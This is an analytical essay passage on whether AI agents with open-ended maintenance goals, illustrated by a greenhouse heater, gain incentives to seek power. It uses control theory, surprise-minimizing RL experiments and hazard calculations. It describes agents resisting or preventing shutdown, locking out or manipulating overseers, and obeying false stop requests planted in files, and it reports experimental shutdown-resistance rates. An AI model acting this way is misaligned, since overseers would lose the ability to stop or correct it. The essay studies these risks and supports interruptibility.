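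The same reasoning applies to memory. Suppose the thermometer reads 19 at midnight in two cases, but the agent refilled the fuel tank that afternoon in only one of them. The chance of a warm dawn is 90% with a full tank and 10% without. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two cases must bet the same way in both, and its average regret on them is at least 0.44. Nayebi extends this to *regimes*, lasting conditions that change which bet is right. If a strike at the fuel supplier would change the right bet, a competent agent has to keep track of whether there is a strike. This is a more precise version of Conant and Ashby's time-varying model.

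The bets so far show only whether the agent considers an outcome more likely than not. Nayebi proves that even if the agent answers every such bet perfectly, the actual probabilities can remain undetermined. Recovering them requires the agent to also choose between betting on the outcome and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning. The midnight fuel price served the same purpose in the frost example. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a single lottery.

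All of this depends on the tests including enough cases in which one answer is clearly right and enough in which the other is. Otherwise, an agent that always gives the same answer could score well. If the greenhouse stays warm until dawn on 999 nights in 1,000, an agent that always predicts warmth will be right on all but one of them. Nayebi stresses that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between situations that its goals never test. For example, an agent tested only on varied weather doesn't need to understand the electricity grid, and adding an unreliable grid to the tests still wouldn't require it to understand the grower.

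### When a narrow task selects for a broad model

An agent might have to keep a greenhouse between 18 and 22 degrees in a town or on a remote island. In the town, it has a quick electric heater, a reliable power supply and a repair firm nearby. Feedback deals with nearly every disturbance, and the agent can call the firm about the rest. On the island, the heater burns diesel, which a boat delivers once a month. If the agent orders too little before a cold spell, it can't correct the mistake in time, so it has to predict the weather, the heater's fuel use and the boat's reliability several weeks ahead.

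The island agent needs a broader model because four things are true of its task:

- Some disturbances can push the temperature out of range before a response to the temperature itself would work.
- The right response differs from case to case, depending on facts about distant parts of the environment.
- The agent has to act on those facts, or at least learn them, before the trouble arrives.
- Its choices affect what it can do later, so choosing the best action for the next hour isn't enough.

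Removing any of these shrinks the model the agent needs. With a large enough fuel tank, for example, it could order the same amount every month and ignore the boat's reliability. Even on the island, the model has to cover only what affects the decision. The agent needs to know how often the boat is late, but it needs to know why only if that would help it predict the next delay.

How much of the environment an agent needs to model also depends on how its success is judged. Suppose an agent handles everything except a power failure that happens one day in a thousand. It keeps the greenhouse in range on 99.9% of days, so a grower who judges it by its average has almost no reason to prefer an agent that understands power failures. But over ten years it is almost certain to fail at least once, which is unacceptable if one cold night would kill an irreplaceable collection of plants. The agent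 also couldn't learn from that failure, because the plants would already be dead, so it would need to know about power failures from some other source.

Many AI agents already have such a source. Someone who wants a greenhouse looked after may well use a general-purpose agent trained on many kinds of tasks. Richens and colleagues suggest that such training produces an implicit world model, which could support tasks the agent never saw in training. An agent like this might know a good deal about power grids and fuel markets before anyone asks it to control a heater. The upkeep task wouldn't have selected for that knowledge, but the agent could still use it.

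## Does better regulation require more control over the environment?

An agent that understands the electricity grid may be unable to control it, and may not need to. An agent can make a variable steadier in at least six ways, only some of which extend its control beyond the greenhouse.

| Strategy | In the greenhouse | What the agent has to control |
|---|---|---|
| **Add responses** | Fit a cooler beside the heater | More equipment in the greenhouse |
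| **Predict** | Read the forecast and start heating early | Nothing new, though it needs more information |
| **Store reserves** | Keep a full fuel tank | A stock of fuel |
| **Shield the variable** | Insulate the walls | The building |
| **Remove the source of disturbance** | Keep visitors out so that nobody leaves the door open | Whatever causes the trouble, including people |
| **Move somewhere quieter** | Grow the plants in a cellar under lamps | A new site, but less that can go wrong there |

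In Ashby's table, giving the regulator a new response adds a column, and removing a disturbance deletes a row. Either change can reduce the number of outcomes, so the law of requisite variety gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

The choice of strategy matters a great deal for safety. Removing the source of disturbances leads most directly to resource-control power, because many disturbances come from people. The postal AI that stages a coup to stop anyone from sending packages follows this strategy. Large enough reserves can also harm others. If the agent on the remote island bought every litre of diesel to prepare for a long winter, its neighbours would have no fuel. But insulation, forecasts and a second heater would take almost nothing from anyone.

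### How much strength is enough?

A small model shows how far these strategies can replace one another. Let x be the greenhouse's temperature minus 20 degrees. Each hour, the agent changes the temperature by u and the weather changes it by d, so that

x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t) + d(t).

The agent can heat or cool by at most U degrees an hour, the weather can push by at most W, and x must stay between −B and B. The agent sees the temperature before it acts, but not the coming push. If it starts in range, it can guarantee staying there forever exactly when

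U ≥ W and B ≥ W.

We can call U ≥ W the strength condition and B ≥ W the tolerance condition. The proof has three parts:

- **Tolerance is necessary.** After the agent has acted, the weather can still push the temperature W degrees either way. The two possible results are 2W apart and the range is 2B wide, so both fit only if B ≥ W.
- **Strength is necessary.** If U is less than W, a long cold spell can lower the temperature by at least W − U every hour whatever the agent does, so the temperature eventually leaves the range.
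- **Together they are enough.** Each hour, the agent moves the temperature W degrees towards 20, or all the way if it is closer than that. The deviation is then at most B − W, and the weather can add at most W.

The grower allows the temperature to vary by 2 degrees either way. If the weather can change it by up to 1.5 degrees an hour, equipment that can heat or cool by 1.5 degrees an hour is enough to guarantee that it stays in that range. Equipment ten times as strong would not improve that guarantee.

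Now suppose the agent sees each push in advance. It can set u = −d and hold the temperature still, so it no longer needs any tolerance, but it still needs strength. If the weather can push by 3 degrees an hour and the agent can heat by only 2.5, a cold spell lowers the temperature by half a degree an hour. A greenhouse that starts at 20 degrees leaves its range in the fifth hour, even with a perfect forecast. A longer forecast might let the agent preheat the greenhouse to 22 degrees, but this would gain only four hours.

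A forecast that can be wrong by up to 1 degree requires a tolerance of 1 degree. In this model, more accurate prediction reduces the tolerance required but not the strength required.

The other strategies change U or W. A cooler increases U on hot days, and reserves stop U from falling to zero when a delivery is late. Insulating the greenhouse, removing a source of disturbance and moving somewhere quieter all reduce W, so an agent that is too weak can meet the strength condition without becoming stronger.

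Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, derive conditions under which no controller can keep a linear system within its target set. Applied to the greenhouse model, their formula implies that the agent can't guarantee success if, for some number of steps k,

kW > B + (k − 1)U.

With k = 1, the inequality becomes W > B, which violates the tolerance condition. As k grows, it approaches W > U, which violates the strength condition.

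Their results also cover systems that shrink or amplify their own deviations. Suppose a fraction λ of each deviation carries over to the next hour, so that x(t + 1) = λx(t) + u(t) + d(t). If λ is below 1, the strength condition becomes U + (1 − λ)B ≥ W. With λ = 0.5 and the grower's tolerance of 2 degrees, the greenhouse itself corrects up to 1 degree an hour, so the agent has to supply only 0.5 degrees against pushes of 1.5.

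If λ is above 1, deviations grow by themselves and the agent needs U ≥ λW. With λ = 1.5, for example, it must be 1.5 times as strong as the weather. Widening the range doesn't reduce this requirement. In this case a forecast does reduce it, to U ≥ W, because an agent that cancels each push as it arrives leaves no deviation to grow.

Trodden and his co-authors are partly concerned with attackers who tamper with control signals. Unlike the weather, such an attacker can choose the worst push at every step. An agent that insists on a guarantee against every possible sequence of pushes may therefore want much more strength than it would ever use.

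### Staying where success is possible

A *robust control invariant set* is a set of states in which some controller can keep the system forever, despite any disturbances within set limits. The regulating set that Virgo and colleagues define is similar, but it describes what one particular agent does rather than what some controller could do.

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin built *viability theory* around such questions. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, he rejects the assumption that mathematics is useful only with a deterministic or probabilistic model. The greenhouse model illustrates his point, since it limits the size of the weather's pushes but assigns them no probabilities.

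The theory's central concept is the *viability kernel*, the set of starting states from which some choice of actions keeps the system acceptable forever. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, computed it for miniature race cars that had to stay on a track. A car that is on the track but going too fast to make the next bend is outside the kernel, even though its present state is acceptable.

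To find the kernel, we start with every acceptable state and delete each one from which no action leads to a state still on the list. We repeat this until there are no more states to delete. If there are disturbances, the action must lead to a state still on the list under every possible disturbance.

Suppose the weather can change the greenhouse's temperature by 1.5 degrees an hour and the agent can correct only 1 degree. The first round leaves the temperatures within 1.5 degrees of 20, the second leaves those within 1 degree, and the third leaves none. The agent can therefore guarantee at most two hours in range. If it can correct 1.5 degrees, the first round removes no temperatures, so the kernel is already the whole range from 18 to 22 degrees and more strength couldn't enlarge it.

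The same calculation can include reserves. Suppose heating the greenhouse through the coldest possible night takes 12 litres of fuel, and a delivery arrives every morning. A greenhouse at 20 degrees with 5 litres in the tank at dusk is in range but outside the kernel. This gives the agent a reason to obtain 7 more litres, but no more than that.

That conclusion depends on knowing the worst case. An agent that isn't sure how cold the night could get, or whether the delivery will come, has a reason to keep a margin. Liniger and Lygeros added a similar margin to allow for errors in their calculation. In simulations and experiments, the more cautious kernel led to safer driving and slightly longer lap times.

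If disturbances can be arbitrarily strong, no finite U can keep the greenhouse in range forever. A push of more than U + 2B degrees takes it out of range from any starting temperature. If such a push has the same small chance every hour, it will eventually happen. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) therefore defines a kernel for a chosen confidence level, such as a 99% chance of satisfying the constraints.

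The benefit of more strength depends on how quickly large disturbances become rare. Suppose the hourly push follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 degree. It exceeds 3 degrees in either direction about once in 370 hours, 4 degrees once in 16,000 and 5 degrees once in 1.7 million. Increasing the agent's strength from 3 degrees to 5 therefore removes nearly all the remaining risk. But if the chance of a push larger than s degrees is 1/s², the same increase only reduces the chance of a push exceeding the agent's strength from 1 in 9 to 1 in 25. To reduce that chance by a factor of 100, the agent would have to become ten times as strong.

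If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, a system that must withstand them always has some reason to become stronger, but that reason may be tiny. The argument that maintenance goals lead an AI to seek power therefore requires disturbances that are both severe and common enough to justify the effort of gaining power.

### From robustness to resource control

The greenhouse agent has a reason to seek goal-robust power, meaning enough heat, fuel and information to handle likely problems. Levinstein and Rushing ask whether AI in general also has a reason to seek resource-control power, and the same question applies to the greenhouse agent.

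They distinguish a third kind, *goal-agnostic power*, which is being in a position to achieve a wide variety of goals. It is relative to what an observer knows. Someone who has no idea what an agent wants can still guess that money would help it. The concept is useful for forecasting the behaviour of an AI with unknown goals, but we know the greenhouse agent's goal, so we can ask which resources would help it achieve that goal.

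Levinstein and Rushing compare goal-robust power to controlling the centre of a chessboard. A strong position helps against many possible replies, even though the player may not know how the game will end. They expect capable agents to seek such positions. But what counts as a strong position depends on the goal, the agent's abilities and what it already has. A car helps someone get to work on time only if they can drive. A mathematician might cross the street for $10 million but would not spend most of her life getting rich, because this would leave little time for mathematics.

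A planning agent works backwards from its goal to the conditions needed to achieve it. For the greenhouse to be warm at dawn, the heater must run, which requires electricity from the grid or a generator. At each step, the agent can either control what might fail or depend on it less.

Suppose the grid fails one day in 1,000, and a backup generator fails to start one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the greenhouse loses power one day in 100,000. If the agent instead took over the grid and made power cuts ten times rarer, the greenhouse would lose power one day in 10,000. The generator results in a tenth as many outages as the takeover, costs far less and is much less likely to make enemies.

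So the step from goal-robust power to resource control fails for an ordinary power cut, but it is harder to dismiss when one event could defeat every backup. For example, the grower could switch off the heater, the generator and the agent together. In the model, this would set U to zero, so even a very strong heater would provide no protection. If the agent counted being switched off as a failure, it might gain more from influencing the grower than from buying more equipment. But if "until further notice" means that the goal ends when the grower says so, being switched off is not a failure.

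Levinstein and Rushing also think taking over could be among an AI's best options if it saw people as a threat to its survival, or needed large amounts of a material that people need. A single greenhouse needs few materials, so the threat from people is the more relevant case. The agent's options also depend on what it can do at the start. An agent that controls only a heater and a vent might find it easiest to ask the grower for a generator, while one that could easily manipulate people or break into computer systems would have other options.

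They conclude that we should be agnostic about whether an AI would seek power dangerously until we know its goal and how it could robustly achieve it. They estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

One of their examples also shows the limits of focusing on familiar resources. They suggest that an AI calculating digits of π might fill the galaxy with hardy microbes that do the calculation, rather than turn the universe into computers, because the microbes would better survive accidents and enemies. The AI wouldn't need to seize the resources we usually associate with power, but people might not be much safer.

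### Agents trained to avoid surprise

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers trained agents whose only goal was to make their surroundings predictable. These experiments show which of the six strategies the agents learned.

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded an agent for reaching states similar to those it had already experienced in the same episode. After each step, the agent updated a model p of how likely each state was. Its reward for reaching state s was

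log p(s).

On a base-2 logarithmic scale, a state with a probability of ½ earns a reward of −1, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 earns about −10. If the model is accurate, maximizing the average reward minimizes the entropy of the states the agent visits. This entropy is close to Conant and Ashby's measure of good regulation, but it covers the agent's whole state rather than one chosen outcome.

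In Tetris, blocks pile up unless the player completes rows to clear them. An agent trained to seek familiar states received no reward for clearing rows or surviving, but after 3,000 rounds of training it played almost perfectly and didn't lose. It learned to keep the board nearly empty because a full board would have been unfamiliar. In versions of the shooting game Doom, agents trained the same way learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. By contrast, agents trained to seek novelty built ever more varied piles of blocks in Tetris and made the humanoid jump off the cliff.

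In another game, enemies chased the agent through a building with a safe room on the far side. The doors were in different places each time, so searching for them increased surprise at first but reduced it later. The agent learned to search only when Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for exploring. It then moved to a quieter place, whereas the Tetris agent stayed and dealt with each new block.

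These results depended on the environment. Berseth and colleagues chose games in which things change even if the agent does nothing useful. They expected the method to do poorly on most Atari games, where an agent can keep things predictable with little effort.

*Transactive control*, which uses prices to influence when people use energy, is an example closer to everyday regulation. In a simulated energy system, *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added a small reward for predictability to a controller's usual reward, and energy use became steadier. The disturbances that the controller smoothed out came from people's own behaviour.

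*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that can see only part of their surroundings. One example is an agent in a field with a goat. If the agent wants only to make its next observation predictable, it can go where there is nothing to see. If it wants to be certain about the present state of the field, it will find the goat and watch it. If it also wants that state to stay the same, it may build a fence around the goat.

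They tested these incentives in a small world with an empty "dark" room and a "busy" room full of moving particles. The agent could see only a small area around itself, but it could permanently stop a particle by tagging it. The results resembled the goat example:

- Agents that minimized surprise in their observations often hid in the dark room and left the particles moving.
- Agents rewarded for gaining information about the world's state found the particles and watched them, but generally didn't stop them.
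- Agents that minimized the entropy of the states they believed the world had passed through went to the busy room and stopped the particles.

Agents of the last type, which used a method called IC2, also learned to shoot approaching monsters in Doom and to immobilize a bouncing box in a 3D room. Their rewards were not defined in terms of particles, monsters or boxes. Rhinehart and colleagues ran the training three times for each method and evaluated each trained agent in 50 episodes.

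This is the clearest experimental support for a link between regulation and control. It also shows that the link depends on what the agent models. An agent that didn't know about the particles would have no reason to stop them, so Rhinehart and colleagues trained a separate policy to explore and collect data for the agent's world model.

But the experiment also made control unusually attractive. Tagging was permanent and the particles couldn't resist it. More importantly, the goal covered everything that the agent's model represented. A moving particle counted against the agent even if it was in another room and could never affect the agent. The grower's instruction covers only the temperature of one greenhouse, so an agent following it would have no reason to fence in a goat unless the goat might break the glass.

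Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots sharing an environment would probably learn to trap or disable one another if given the objective the researchers propose. A robot with this objective might also learn to trap or destroy living things around it, unless it expected cooperation to reduce its future uncertainty more effectively. The warning is most relevant to an agent told to keep everything predictable. If the agent has a narrower maintenance goal, the warning applies only to people and animals that could disturb the variable it regulates.

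### The dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle* holds that organisms act to keep their long-run surprise low. Critics ask why animals don't then find a dark, quiet room and stay there. This "dark room" problem is a well-known one for theories in which agents minimize surprise.

Experiments have continued to find this behaviour. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in two small worlds. In one, butterflies moved at random, and an agent that minimized surprise learned to catch them because this stopped the scene from changing. In the other, a maze where only the agent could move, the same kind of agent stood still. An agent that maximized surprise explored the maze but avoided catching the butterflies.

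Hugessen and colleagues therefore built an agent that switched between the two objectives. After each episode, it received feedback on the absolute difference between the entropy of the states it had visited and the entropy of the states visited by an agent acting at random. The agent learned to choose whichever objective gave it more influence over how varied its experience was.

In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) repeated the comparison with 15 training runs per method. SMiRL caught 2.71 butterflies per episode, against 2.29 for random movement. In the maze, it reached the exit about 1% of the time even in its best stretch of 20 episodes.

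They rewarded their own agent for learning how the environment works and penalized it for randomness it couldn't learn to predict. It caught 3.47 butterflies per episode. Its success rate at reaching the maze exit peaked at 79% but fell to 4% by the end of training. They consider the fall consistent with their theory, since the agent had little left to learn and wasn't rewarded for reaching the exit. A standard curiosity method also did well in both worlds, so the experiment doesn't show that their method is necessary.

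Defenders of the free-energy principle reply that surprise depends on what an agent expects. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), agents have prior beliefs, some of them innate, that make states such as dehydration surprising. Most agents would also be very surprised to be shut in a dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might be content to stay there. Furutanpey and Dustdar point out that this reply doesn't apply to an agent without such preferences.

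The grower's range constrains the greenhouse agent roughly as hunger constrains an animal. An unheated cellar at a constant 12 degrees would be predictable, but moving the plants there would fail the instruction. A cellar with lamps that held the plants at 20 degrees would satisfy it. The agent can therefore retreat instead of taking control if it can find a quiet place where the variable is also in range.

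A retreat protects the agent only from disturbances that don't also occur in the new location. In the cellar, the plants would no longer be exposed to wind or frost, but they would depend on the lamps for light and heat. The agent would then need to guard less against the weather and more against power failures.

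## Does a goal with no end date create an extra incentive to seek power?

The last step in the argument from upkeep to power is that rare failures become likely if a job lasts long enough, so an agent with no end date has more reason to prepare for them. How much more depends on how the agent weighs the distant future and whether it can fix failures. The calculations below illustrate this with invented numbers.

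### How risk accumulates

The *hazard*, p, is the probability at each time step that the variable leaves the good set. If p is constant, the chance of lasting n steps without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a hazard of 0.001 an hour, the greenhouse has a 37% chance of staying in range for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and a 0.005% chance of staying in range for 10,000 hours. Halving the hazard raises these chances to 61% and 0.67%, multiplying the chance of success by 1.6 for the shorter period and by about 150 for the longer one.

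If the job never ends, both chances fall to zero. More generally, let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the hazards at successive steps, none of them equal to 1. The chance of never failing is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

and it is positive only if the hazards have a finite sum. Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the product is at most e raised to minus the sum, which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, then from some step onwards the remaining hazards add up to less than 1, so the chance of surviving all of them is above zero.

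The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the hazards fall fast enough. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving forever is one half.

If an agent's only aim is literally to succeed forever, every policy with a constant hazard therefore scores zero, and the agent has no incentive to choose a lower constant hazard over a higher one. But suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that some elaborate plan would make the hazards fall fast enough for lasting success to be possible. It then has an overriding incentive to reduce risk, because that plan beats every policy that scores exactly zero, however much it harms others.

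*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) considers what such a plan might involve. Eubanks argues that a single system must keep getting better at predicting its environment to last indefinitely, and adds that, in practice, learning to control an environment is a good way to predict it. This is close to the argument that upkeep creates a reason to seek power. The alternative to relying on a single system is to make copies. Suppose someone keeps data on one hard drive in the first year, two in the second and so on, replacing any that fail. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year, the data has a 29% chance of lasting forever.

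Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) proved in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that much slower copying is enough. The number of copies needs to grow only with the logarithm of time. Suppose a grower wants to preserve a rare orchid, and each greenhouse that holds it has a 1% chance a year of losing its plants, independently of the others. Cuttings from the survivors can restock any that fail. If the grower keeps one greenhouse for the first nine years, two until year 99, three until year 999 and so on, the orchid has about a 90% chance of never dying out. The grower would need seven greenhouses in year one million.

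So even an endless goal doesn't by itself require resources to grow quickly. But this assumes that the copies fail independently. If some event could destroy every copy at once, and its yearly probability never falls, the chance of lasting forever is zero again. Sandberg and Armstrong expect these shared risks to dominate in practice, and then further copies bring no advantage. An agent that wanted to improve its chances would have to deal with the shared risks themselves, which might include the grower's decision to close all the greenhouses.

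### How much does the distant future count?

A less extreme agent would add up the hours in range, giving later hours less weight. Let γ be the weight of each hour relative to the hour before. An hour a week from now counts 18% as much as the present hour if γ = 0.99, and 98% as much if γ = 0.9999.

Suppose that the first failure is final, because the plants die. Each further hour then adds γ(1 − p) times as much expected value as the hour before it, and the total is

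1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The table shows this value for a hazard of 0.001 and how much the value would rise if the agent halved or removed the hazard.

| Weight on the next hour (γ) | Value at p = 0.001 | Gain from halving p | Gain from removing p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.99** | 91 | 5% | 10% |
| **0.999** | 500 | 33% | 100% |
| **0.9999** | 909 | 83% | 1,000% |

The denominator of the formula equals (1 − γ) + γp, where the first term reflects the agent's impatience and the second the risk of failure. An impatient agent gains little from extra safety because it cares little about the additional hours. As γ approaches 1, the value approaches 1/p, so halving the hazard doubles that limit.

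A long horizon can therefore greatly strengthen the incentive. A patient agent that could remove the hazard by taking control of the electricity grid would raise the value elevenfold, before subtracting any losses from doing so. But it would gain just as much from a cellar, a generator or anything else that removed the same hazard.

### When the agent can repair a failure

A greenhouse that drops to 17 degrees for an hour usually recovers. Let r be the probability, for each hour out of range, that the greenhouse returns to its range in the next. In the long run, departures and returns must balance, so the share of time in range multiplied by p equals the share out of range multiplied by r. The share of time in range is therefore

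r / (r + p).

If r is 0.1, so that a repair takes ten hours on average, the greenhouse is in range 99.0% of the time with a hazard of 0.001 and 99.5% with a hazard of 0.0005. Halving the hazard therefore gains about 0.5 percentage points, however long the job lasts. Because only the ratio of p to r matters, the agent could get the same benefit by asking for a repair contract that doubles the speed of repairs.

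Most real jobs involve both kinds of failure. Suppose that each hour there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a repairable fault and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fire that destroys the greenhouse. For an agent with γ = 0.9999, halving the rate of faults is worth about 0.5%, while halving the risk of fire is worth about 5%, even though fires are a hundred times rarer. So the extra incentive from a long horizon comes almost entirely from failures that nobody can undo. Permanent shutdown with no replacement is also such a failure if the agent counts only what happens to the greenhouse.

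### Shutdown and the unfinished task

Levinstein and Rushing expect an advanced AI to protect its own survival, or that of a successor with the same goals, at least until it has fully achieved what it wants. An agent with an achievement goal can reach that point. Soares (2017) uses the example of filling a cauldron in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. An agent that only has to fill the cauldron once loses nothing if someone switches it off afterwards. But if the cauldron must still be full when an inspector arrives, the agent has a reason to guard it against leaks and visitors who might drink from it. This turns the achievement goal into a maintenance goal that ends with the inspection.

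The greenhouse agent's work is never complete. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an extreme example of such an agent, a superintelligence that wants to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, groups this superintelligence with agents that maximize paperclips or diamonds, since all of them could use more matter and energy.

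The goal of keeping the button pressed "as long as possible" makes duration a quantity to maximize, so the agent has reason to do more than put a brick on the button. With no discounting and a constant probability p of release at each step, the button stays pressed for an average of 1/p steps. Halving p therefore doubles the expected duration, whether from one year to two or from a million years to two million. An agent that cares about the share of time in range has much less to gain, because that share can't exceed 100%.

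The LessWrong page makes an exception for low-impact agents whose goals require only a limited region of space and time and limited effort. Such an agent might acquire only the minimum it needs. The grower's instruction is limited in space, but it applies until the grower gives notice.

Whether a shutdown counts as a failure depends on how the agent keeps score.

| What the score counts | What the agent expects from being switched off |
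|---|---|
| **Hours in range, whoever maintains them** | A loss, unless something equally good takes over |
| **Hours in range while the agent runs** | A loss, even if a better agent takes over |
| **Failures while the agent runs, as penalties** | A gain, because it can't fail once it has stopped |
| **Share of its running time spent in range** | A small gain after a good run, a small loss after a bad one |

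Making the goal conditional on the agent running can therefore remove the reason to resist, leave it in place or reverse it. The grower's "until further notice" has a similar problem. If the agent succeeds by having no failure before the notice arrives, then with a hazard of 0.001 per hour, its chance of success is 90% if the notice comes after 100 hours and 37% if it comes after 1,000, so it would do best by getting the grower to end the job early.

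*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make it more or less likely that someone will press it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. Several of the assumptions are familiar principles of rational choice, such as transitivity. The most important for shutdown is that the agent cares only about what happens next, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

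Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise want to keep working until someone asks it to stop. An urgent request is evidence that continuing could do serious harm, and an agent that respects people's wishes might also prefer to comply simply because it was asked.

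This reply works for an agent that cares about something besides its task. If the greenhouse agent's score depends only on the temperature, the grower's request gives it no evidence that the score is wrong, only that someone may be about to switch it off. General-purpose agents trained to follow instructions respond to more than a single score, so Thorstad's objection has more force for them.

### The grower as a disturbance

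From the agent's side, a grower who turns off the heater is a disturbance, just like a frost. A grower who changes the target to 15 degrees is one too, if the agent still pursues the old target. Each disturbance is a row in Ashby's table. The agent could add a column, such as a hidden battery, or delete the row, perhaps by locking the grower out.

The same row applies to a thermostat, but a thermostat has no response to it. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), AI differs from ordinary machines in being able to model a stop mechanism and act to defeat it. The agent needs both abilities, since a model of the mechanism is no use to an agent that can't affect it.

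When the grower oversees the agent, the grower becomes the regulator and the agent's mistakes become the disturbances. If three kinds of mistake each need a different correction, a control panel with two buttons isn't enough. The rate of feedback also limits the grower's control. A grower who answers 20 yes-or-no questions a day gives the agent at most 20 bits of guidance. If the agent makes 1,000 choices a day, each with two equally likely right answers that only the grower knows, at least 980 bits of uncertainty remain.

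People may be able to keep control of more complex AI systems without learning to think faster, because differences that don't affect the outcome, like the songs on the greenhouse radio, don't add to the variety an overseer needs. The agent may make a million decisions a day of which only ten matter to the grower. The grower may also be able to explain once what matters and never have to answer the same question again. We can't tell from the law of requisite variety whether the number of important decisions will grow.

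An off switch also reduces the variety an overseer needs. Like the spring latch on the vent, it produces the same result against many disturbances, so the no-repetition condition doesn't hold. A grower who doesn't know why the agent is ordering 10,000 litres of diesel can still stop it. However, the switch helps only if "off" is in the grower's good set. In January, switching off the agent might kill the plants, so the grower needs an ordinary thermostat that can take over.

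The switch also has to keep working when the agent's goal gives it a reason to disable the switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines *interruptibility* as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the mechanisms. It recommends building these mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning loop, with interventions ranging from slowing the agent down to isolating or terminating it. In Ashby's terms, having several interventions gives overseers more possible responses, and keeping the mechanisms outside the reasoning loop prevents the agent from removing those responses.

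### Do agents with standing tasks resist interruption?

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested whether AI agents would accept shutdown. Most used finite tasks, so there is little evidence about maintenance goals.

Thorstad reviews one of the largest such experiments, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 and GPT-5 resisted in 2% of trials or fewer, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that the shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

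Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested whether a similar result came from a drive to survive. In the original setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately accepted the shutdown in 7% of 1,000 episodes. When the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the maths, it accepted every time, even when told that a newer model would replace it. It also always accepted a shutdown that came after it had submitted its answers. The researchers concluded that the model had mostly been trying to finish its task under ambiguous instructions.

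That explanation does little to ease concerns about maintenance goals. In the comments, one critic argued that a model can recognize that shutdown would interfere with its task and still decide to obey a clear instruction. Someone replied that the experiment gave evidence only of this narrow reasoning about the present task, not of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The argument that maintenance goals create an incentive to seek power needs only the narrow reasoning. An agent that heats a greenhouse could have no desire to survive and still infer that the heating will stop if it is shut down. Its task never finishes, so shutdown would always interfere with it.

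Newer models usually stop when asked. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions and presented the sessions to seven models, in 63,000 tests altogether. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of cases on the three sets of tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the third set, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

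Some agents gave a reason for continuing that wouldn't apply to an endless job. In 5% to 14% of the non-compliant responses, depending on the set, the agent explained that the task was nearly finished. In another 12% to 26%, the agent put the task ahead of the request, which an agent doing upkeep could do at any time. Results from finite tasks could therefore either overstate or understate how often an agent doing upkeep would resist. Non-compliance was lowest on all three sets when agents were told that the task had been cancelled, as we would expect if they resist mainly for the sake of the task.

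The authority behind a stop request matters too. Without the signature check, Fable 5's non-compliance on the third set rose from zero to 23%. In a separate test, Biyani and colleagues hid false stop requests in files that the agents read, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32. An agent looking after a greenhouse should ignore a burglar who tells it to stop, so its designers can't solve the problem by making it obey everyone.

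Two other studies involve tasks closer to upkeep. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a model controlling a robot dog on patrol acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. A test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires an agent to keep a service available while an automated process repeatedly scales it down. Resisting that process is part of the assignment, so success would be better evidence of the agent's ability than of what it would do against its operator's wishes.

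Biyani and colleagues also point out that their method measures only how an agent responds once a request arrives. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would score as fully compliant. This gap matters especially for long jobs, which give an agent more time to influence the people around it.

A direct test would ask the same agent to hold the temperature in the same simulated greenhouse until Friday, until further notice, or for as long as possible. It would also vary whether a reliable thermostat takes over after a shutdown. If the agent resists shutdown to protect the temperature, it should resist less often when the thermostat will take over. If it resists just as often, it has another reason for resisting.

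## Do general theorems about power-seeking apply to maintenance goals?

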